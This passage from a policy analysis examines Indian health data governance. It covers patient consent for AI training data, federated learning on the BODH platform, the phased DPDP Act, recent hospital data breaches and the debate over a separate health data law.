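Requiring consent for every use of patients' records has drawbacks. If many patients refuse or never answer, the remaining data may be less representative, and asking takes time that public hospitals do not have. One doctor at the roundtables said that in their practice informed consent covers only treatment, while ethics boards review the use of patients' data for research. Ethics review is a safeguard in academic projects, but it less clearly protects patients when a company buys scans to build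 a product. Some participants thought people should be able to expect that nobody will use their medical information commercially to their detriment.

Withdrawing consent is also difficult. A hospital can stop sharing a patient's X-ray, but a developer cannot easily remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Asking patients for separate consent at the start, with a real option to refuse, would therefore protect them better than a right to withdraw later.

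### Sharing data abroad

According to the roundtable report, institutions may share only 10 per cent of their total data with a collaborator outside India. They must first remove all identifying information and go through a health ministry screening committee. The report attributes these rules to the 2023 ethical guidelines on AI from the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the government's medical research body.

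The 10 per cent figure is uncertain because the report does not quote the rule or explain what the figure is a share of, which could be one project's dataset or all of a hospital's data. Sengupta and colleagues discuss the same guidelines in some detail, including their ten principles, but do not mention a cap. Both CIS texts say the guidelines are not binding, so even if the cap exists, a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

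The April 2022 draft of the health data policy would instead have prohibited storing personal data outside India, subject to other laws. But a company could have argued that the ban did not cover anonymised datasets, the kind AI developers are most likely to want, because they are no longer personal data.

### Government platforms since 2024

The government has since built a way for developers to use Indian health data without receiving a copy. In September 2024 the NHA signed an agreement with IIT Kanpur, a public engineering university, for a platform to train and compare medical AI models, according to BioSpectrum's *National Health Authority and IIT Kanpur sign MoU to revolutionise AI* (2024). Ang reports in *India to harness ABDM data to develop public AI* that the models would be tested on data available in the digital health mission.

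The health minister, Jagat Prakash Nadda, launched the Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI, or BODH, in February 2026. Developers can use it to evaluate their models on real health data while the datasets stay where they are, according to News On AIR's *Health Minister Unveils National AI-in-Healthcare Strategy and Data Platform* (2026). The Press Information Bureau describes BODH as a way to test AI tools before large-scale use.

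IIT Kanpur's director, Manindra Agrawal, said developers can also train models through BODH, according to Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit*. The training uses federated learning, in which a developer sends a model to where the records are held. The model learns from them there, and only its updated weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, go back to the developer.

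This partly resolves the conflict between reducing bias and protecting privacy, because a hospital could find out whether an American model misreads Indian X-rays without sharing them. The newspaper's promise of "total privacy" is too strong, though, because trained models sometimes retain details of individual records. The tests will also be only as representative as the data, and private facilities, which provide most healthcare in India, were slow to join the mission.

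The NHA also wants to use BODH beyond diagnosis, to improve AI that handles claims under the state health insurance scheme, according to Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026). The 2024 CIS study deliberately left out insurance, where a biased model could leave a patient without cover rather than without a correct diagnosis.

Nadda launched BODH alongside the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026). According to the strategy, more than 282 million consultations on the government's telemedicine service have used AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses since April 2023. The strategy also points developers to AIKosh, a government platform for datasets. But its preface describes it as a guiding framework and not "a rigid or prescriptive document", so hospitals can still share scans under private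 contracts, subject to the same uncertain rules as before. Chadha (2026), in *Innovation, Frugality and Governance*, argues that biased and uneven results require stronger governance and more representative data, much as CIS did in 2024.

The CIS study and the roundtable report predate the launch of BODH and the strategy. BODH comes close to the outside testing that Sengupta and colleagues recommended, but it does not by itself answer the roundtable participants' objection about consent. A woman whose X-ray is used to train a model has contributed to a product whether or not the X-ray leaves the hospital's server. Millennium Post reports that the NHA's agreement with IIT Kanpur includes a "secure consent framework". To satisfy those participants, the framework would have to require that patients be asked about AI separately from their treatment and get the same care if they refuse.

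## Does India need a separate health data law?

India's general data protection law will bind hospitals from May 2027, but it gives an HIV test result the same legal status as a delivery address. Mohandas thinks health data needs its own law. Her case is strongest on patients' rights against government bodies, because the general law limits those rights, and weaker on leaks, because another statute probably would not have stopped them.

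### How health data lost their special status

The health ministry's draft health data law, DISHA, defined health data broadly. Bedi and Mohandas (2025) write in *Do We Need a Separate Health Data Law in India?* that the definition covered electronic records of a person's physical or mental health, test results, organ donations and details of the clinic she had visited. Clinic details matter because a visit to a psychiatric clinic can reveal almost as much as the diagnosis. New national and state authorities would have enforced its privacy and security rules.

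The government later merged DISHA into its general data protection bill to avoid duplication, according to reports that Mohandas cites. Patients seemed to lose little, since the 2018, 2019 and 2021 versions of the bill all classed health and genetic data as sensitive personal data. Organisations that processed such data would have had extra duties, including getting explicit consent. The bill's definition of health data covered a person's past, present and future health, and any data collected when that person registered for care. Mohandas considered the definition a good guide, though she found it unclear whether it included the health ID.

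The 2022 version of the bill dropped the definition of health data and the category of sensitive personal data, and Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023 without them. By then the government had also dropped DISHA.

For now, government rules from 2011 still class health data as sensitive. Bedi and Mohandas expect the DPDP Act to replace those rules as its provisions take effect, and a legal blog, incontentlaw (2023), attributes the change to section 44. The relevant subsection takes effect on 13 May 2027, the same day as hospitals' main duties under the Act.

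### What the general law means for patients

The change matters less for consent than it first appears, because the law's standard for all personal data is close to explicit consent. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, with a clear affirmative action.

The bigger difference is that organisations can often process personal data without consent. Section 7 lets them use data that a person has voluntarily provided for a stated purpose, unless she objects. The Act's example is a pharmacy customer who gives her details so that the shop can message her a receipt. A clinic could probably rely on the same clause for the symptoms a patient describes at the front desk, whereas the earlier bills would generally have required explicit consent. Hospitals can also process data without consent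 in medical emergencies, epidemics and disasters.

Research has a wider exemption. None of the Act applies to processing necessary for research or statistics, as long as nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the researchers follow set standards. Those standards, in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), cover matters such as security, accuracy and using no more data than necessary. They do not mention consent or ethics review. The digital health mission's policy requires consent for identifiable records, but it is not a statute.

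Patients will be better off in other ways. They will be able to find out which data processors received their data, as Mohandas and her co-authors proposed in 2020. A hospital that suffers a breach will have to tell every affected patient, which the mission's policy does not require. Fines can reach 2.5 billion rupees for poor security and 2 billion for failing to report a breach, according to the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025).

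The Rules contain few provisions specific to healthcare. The main exemption allows clinics, mental health establishments and health professionals to process a child's data without a parent's verifiable consent, and to track children, but only to the extent necessary to protect the child's health. A doctor can therefore open a record for an injured child before a parent arrives.

Section 10 of the Act could restore some of the lost protection. It lets the government designate an organisation, or a class of organisations, as a "significant data fiduciary" on grounds that include the volume and sensitivity of its data. A designated hospital chain would have to appoint a data protection officer in India who answers to its board of directors. It would also have to hire an independent auditor, carry out an audit and an impact assessment every twelve months, and check that its software is unlikely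 to put patients' rights at risk. The main findings would go to the Data Protection Board.

Designating an organisation would restore much of the extra responsibility in the earlier bills, but not their definition of health data. The duties would also attach to the organisation and not to the data, so an HIV result would have more protection at a designated chain than at a small clinic without the designation. Mohandas objects that health data now get this protection only if the executive decides to grant it, when under the earlier bills they would have had it from the outset. The government can also exempt start-ups from several duties, including giving people a privacy notice.

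### What is in force in December 2026

The Press Information Bureau announced the "full operationalisation" of the Act in November 2025, but the government chose to phase it in:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, the legal basis of the Data Protection Board, the power to make rules |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers |
| 13 May 2027 | Consent, security, breach notices, patients' rights, significant data fiduciaries, most penalties |

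A patient therefore cannot yet use any of her new rights against a hospital. The regulator, the Data Protection Board, is not ready either. The IT ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, but an official said it had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Rijo's *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (2026) reports that companies can now apply to become consent managers, but the Board that must approve them has no members. Courts have meanwhile been referring litigants to the Board, according to Chaudhary's *India's Data Protection Board* (2026).

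The government is still adjusting the details. In October 2026 it issued an order to clarify the rules on audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

### Mohandas's argument in 2024

Mohandas researched her 2024 article in September 2023, just after Parliament passed the DPDP Act and two years before the Rules. She argues that the mission's policies are less binding than legislation, so only legislation can secure patients' privacy. The government could have put health provisions in the DPDP Rules or passed a separate statute. She prefers a statute, drawing on DISHA and other countries' health data laws, because the Act deals with all personal data together. The 2025 Rules neither define health data nor add safeguards for it, so the first option is closed for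 now.

Under her second heading, policy, she discusses duplication. For example, the state health insurance scheme has a data protection officer and committee whose duties overlap with those of the mission's own officer. The scheme's 2022 data-sharing guidelines also have a separate privacy section that does not refer to the mission's Health Data Management Policy. Neither the April 2022 draft of that policy nor the paper on the Unified Health Interface mentions CoWIN, which had already issued many of the health IDs.

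Mohandas proposes a single compendium of the rules, which would help hospitals find them, and suggests that medical colleges could teach them. Neither step would decide which rule applies when two conflict. A statute could do that, which is perhaps the article's best argument for one.

The problems Mohandas lists under her third heading, preparedness, make a weaker argument for a separate law. In February 2023, 31 government hospitals were short of 3,000 doctors and 21,000 nurses and support staff. When a family shares a phone, relatives' data can get mixed up, and it is difficult to link several health IDs to one number. During an internet blockade in Kashmir, patients in the state insurance scheme could not access their records or benefits. Mohandas wants the government to give ASHA workers, the community health workers it treats as volunteers, training and devices with prepaid internet.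 Fixing these problems requires money and staff, and a new law would give the same overworked hospitals more to comply with.

### Would a law have prevented the breaches?

Mohandas relies on three security failures, all in government systems:

- In late 2022 a ransomware attack hit five servers at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) in Delhi. It compromised the data of 30 to 40 million patients, according to her article with Bedi in The Quint, and brought patient care to a halt.
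- In June 2023 a bot on the messaging app Telegram reportedly gave out names, Aadhaar numbers and passport numbers from CoWIN to anyone who entered a phone number. The government denied a breach of CoWIN, though Mohandas and Bedi write that a junior minister acknowledged "some form of a data breach".
- In September 2023 a breach of the Jharkhand state portal for AYUSH, the government's term for Ayurveda, yoga, homeopathy and other traditional medicine, reportedly exposed the records of about 320,000 patients.

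Private companies and hospitals had serious data incidents in 2026. In August the Supreme Court agreed to examine a request for a federal investigation into the alleged theft of medical records, insurance details and Aadhaar-linked data of more than 150,000 people, according to the Hindustan Times' *SC to examine plea for CBI probe into alleged breach* (2026). A health technology company that stored the data brought the case, according to Jain's *Health-Tech Company Moves Supreme Court Seeking CBI Probe Into Cyber Attack* (2026). Outlook India's *eMudhra, SBI To Reliance Group* (2026) names Vitraya Technologies among the companies in five major Indian incidents and says investigators are still establishing some details. Also in August, Hyderabad police opened a case after the chief executive of Star Hospitals reported a data leak, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026).

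The largest of these incidents was at a diagnostic centre in Agra around the end of October. Attackers encrypted its main server, deleted the data of about 1.4 million patients and left a message telling the centre to contact them to get the data back, according to Jagran's *आगरा के नामी पैथोलाजी सेंटर पर साइबर हमला* (2026).

A health data law alone would probably not have stopped any of these attacks. Hospitals already have good reasons to avoid ransomware, but they often lack the money and staff to keep their systems secure. However, a law can set minimum standards and require institutions to tell people what happened.

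The general Act will do some of this. In 2024 Mohandas complained that it required "reasonable security safeguards" without explaining what they were. The 2025 Rules partly address this by requiring measures such as encryption, access controls, logs of who has opened a record, and backups or similar precautions so that work can continue after an attack. Backups are the most relevant to AIIMS and Agra, because a hospital with a recent copy of its records can recover without paying a ransom. But the Rules set the same minimum for a hospital as for an online shop, and a health law could be stricter.

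In October 2026, the Act did not yet require the Agra centre to report the attack to patients or the Board. If the attack had happened after 13 May 2027, the centre would have had to inform every affected patient without delay. It would also have had to alert the Board and send it a detailed account within 72 hours, including the causes and any findings about the culprit. Even then, it might struggle to reach patients if their phone numbers were among the deleted data, which is another reason to keep backups.

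Fines are a weaker remedy in the public sector. The Act applies to government bodies, so the Board could fine a public hospital like AIIMS. The money would go to the central government's main account, not to patients, and the hospital would have less to spend on security or care.

In 2023, Mohandas and Bedi argued that CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, should publish its technical findings on such attacks so that other institutions could check for the same weaknesses. It had not published its findings on AIIMS or CoWIN. The Rules will require organisations to send the Board an account of each breach, but do not require anyone to publish it. The government could start publishing CERT-In's findings now, without a new law, as long as it left out details that would help other attackers.

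### The 2024 roundtables

Bedi and Mohandas held three roundtables on health data, in May, August and October 2024, with doctors, lawyers, academics, civil society workers and people from start-ups. They asked where India's existing laws and policies fall short, and whether the country needs a separate health data law or could regulate the data another way. The first meeting covered the main concerns and the details of a possible law. The second compared a new law with changes to existing ones, and the third focused on whether a new law was necessary.

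The participants did not reach a consensus. The report does not include their names or the number who favoured a law, so it shows the range of opinion better than how common each view was.

One participant wanted the sensitive data category back, because without it others could easily access information such as a person's health status or sexual history. Participants in the second roundtable also discussed whether organisations must still protect health data without this category. They must, because the Act's security duty covers all personal data. Some participants thought organisations that process health data could qualify as significant data fiduciaries.

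### The objections to a new law

India's constitution makes the states responsible for public health and hospitals. Participants worried that a central regulator would cause confusion about which ministry, in which government, should handle a complaint. This is a difficulty for enforcement, but it does not rule out a central law. Parliament has passed national laws on HIV and mental healthcare, and one participant cited the mental healthcare law for its definition of informed consent. DISHA also provided for state authorities.

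Delay is a more serious objection. Participants said the general Act had taken seven years, and its main duties will begin almost ten years after the 2017 Supreme Court privacy ruling that prompted it. At that pace, a health law started in 2027 would bind hospitals in about 2037. The government could designate large hospital chains as significant data fiduciaries much faster because that does not require a vote in Parliament.

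Participants also said that small and rural hospitals lack the resources to comply with complex rules. Parliament could give them lighter duties, but each record in the digital health mission stays with the hospital or clinic that made it, so their patients would have weaker protection. A health data law could reduce everyone's paperwork by replacing the overlapping policies, but adding to them would increase it.

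Some participants pointed out that professional rules already bind doctors, who can, for example, lose their licences for breaking the telemedicine guidelines. Another replied that these rules cover only medical practitioners, while many companies now collect health data too. Bedi and Mohandas endorse this reply, though they rarely take a side in their summary of the discussions. The older laws they survey have similar gaps. Draft rules from 2018 would have stopped online pharmacies from disclosing prescriptions to third parties, but the government had not finalised them by early 2025. From May 2027, the DPDP Act will cover companies that collect health data, which weakens this part of the case for a separate law.

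### What Bedi and Mohandas recommend

The authors' recommendations go further than anything the participants agreed on. In the short term, they recommend amending the DPDP Act to add health data provisions on informed consent, security and complaints, and training healthcare providers in data security. The training could begin at once, but calling the amendment short-term seems optimistic because it would need Parliament's approval.

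Their main long-term proposal is a separate law that defines health data, sets up a regulator, and covers data sharing, security and patients' rights. They also recommend a national digital health authority, better coordination between the central and state governments, policies on the ethics of using health data in AI, and stricter measures against breaches. It is unclear whether the regulator and the authority would be the same body. If they are separate, hospitals could face the kind of overlap Mohandas criticised in 2024.

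The report's conclusion is more cautious than its recommendations. It calls for more research into whether a central law is feasible, given how much states differ in infrastructure and health budgets, and whether amending existing laws would be enough. Mohandas had written in her 2024 article that a law like DISHA "would ideally be apt".

Bedi and Mohandas also briefly propose reducing the state's exemptions for processing healthcare data, which may be their most important proposal. Under section 17 of the DPDP Act, government bodies do not have to erase a person's data when she withdraws her consent or asks them to. A woman who received a health ID through CoWIN without agreeing to it therefore could not use the Act to make a government body delete her data. She would have to rely on the mission's 2020 policy, which lets her delete the ID, but in April 2022 the National Health Authority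 proposed removing that clause. Only Parliament can give her a right that the authority cannot take away by revising its policy, either by passing a health data law or by amending the DPDP Act.
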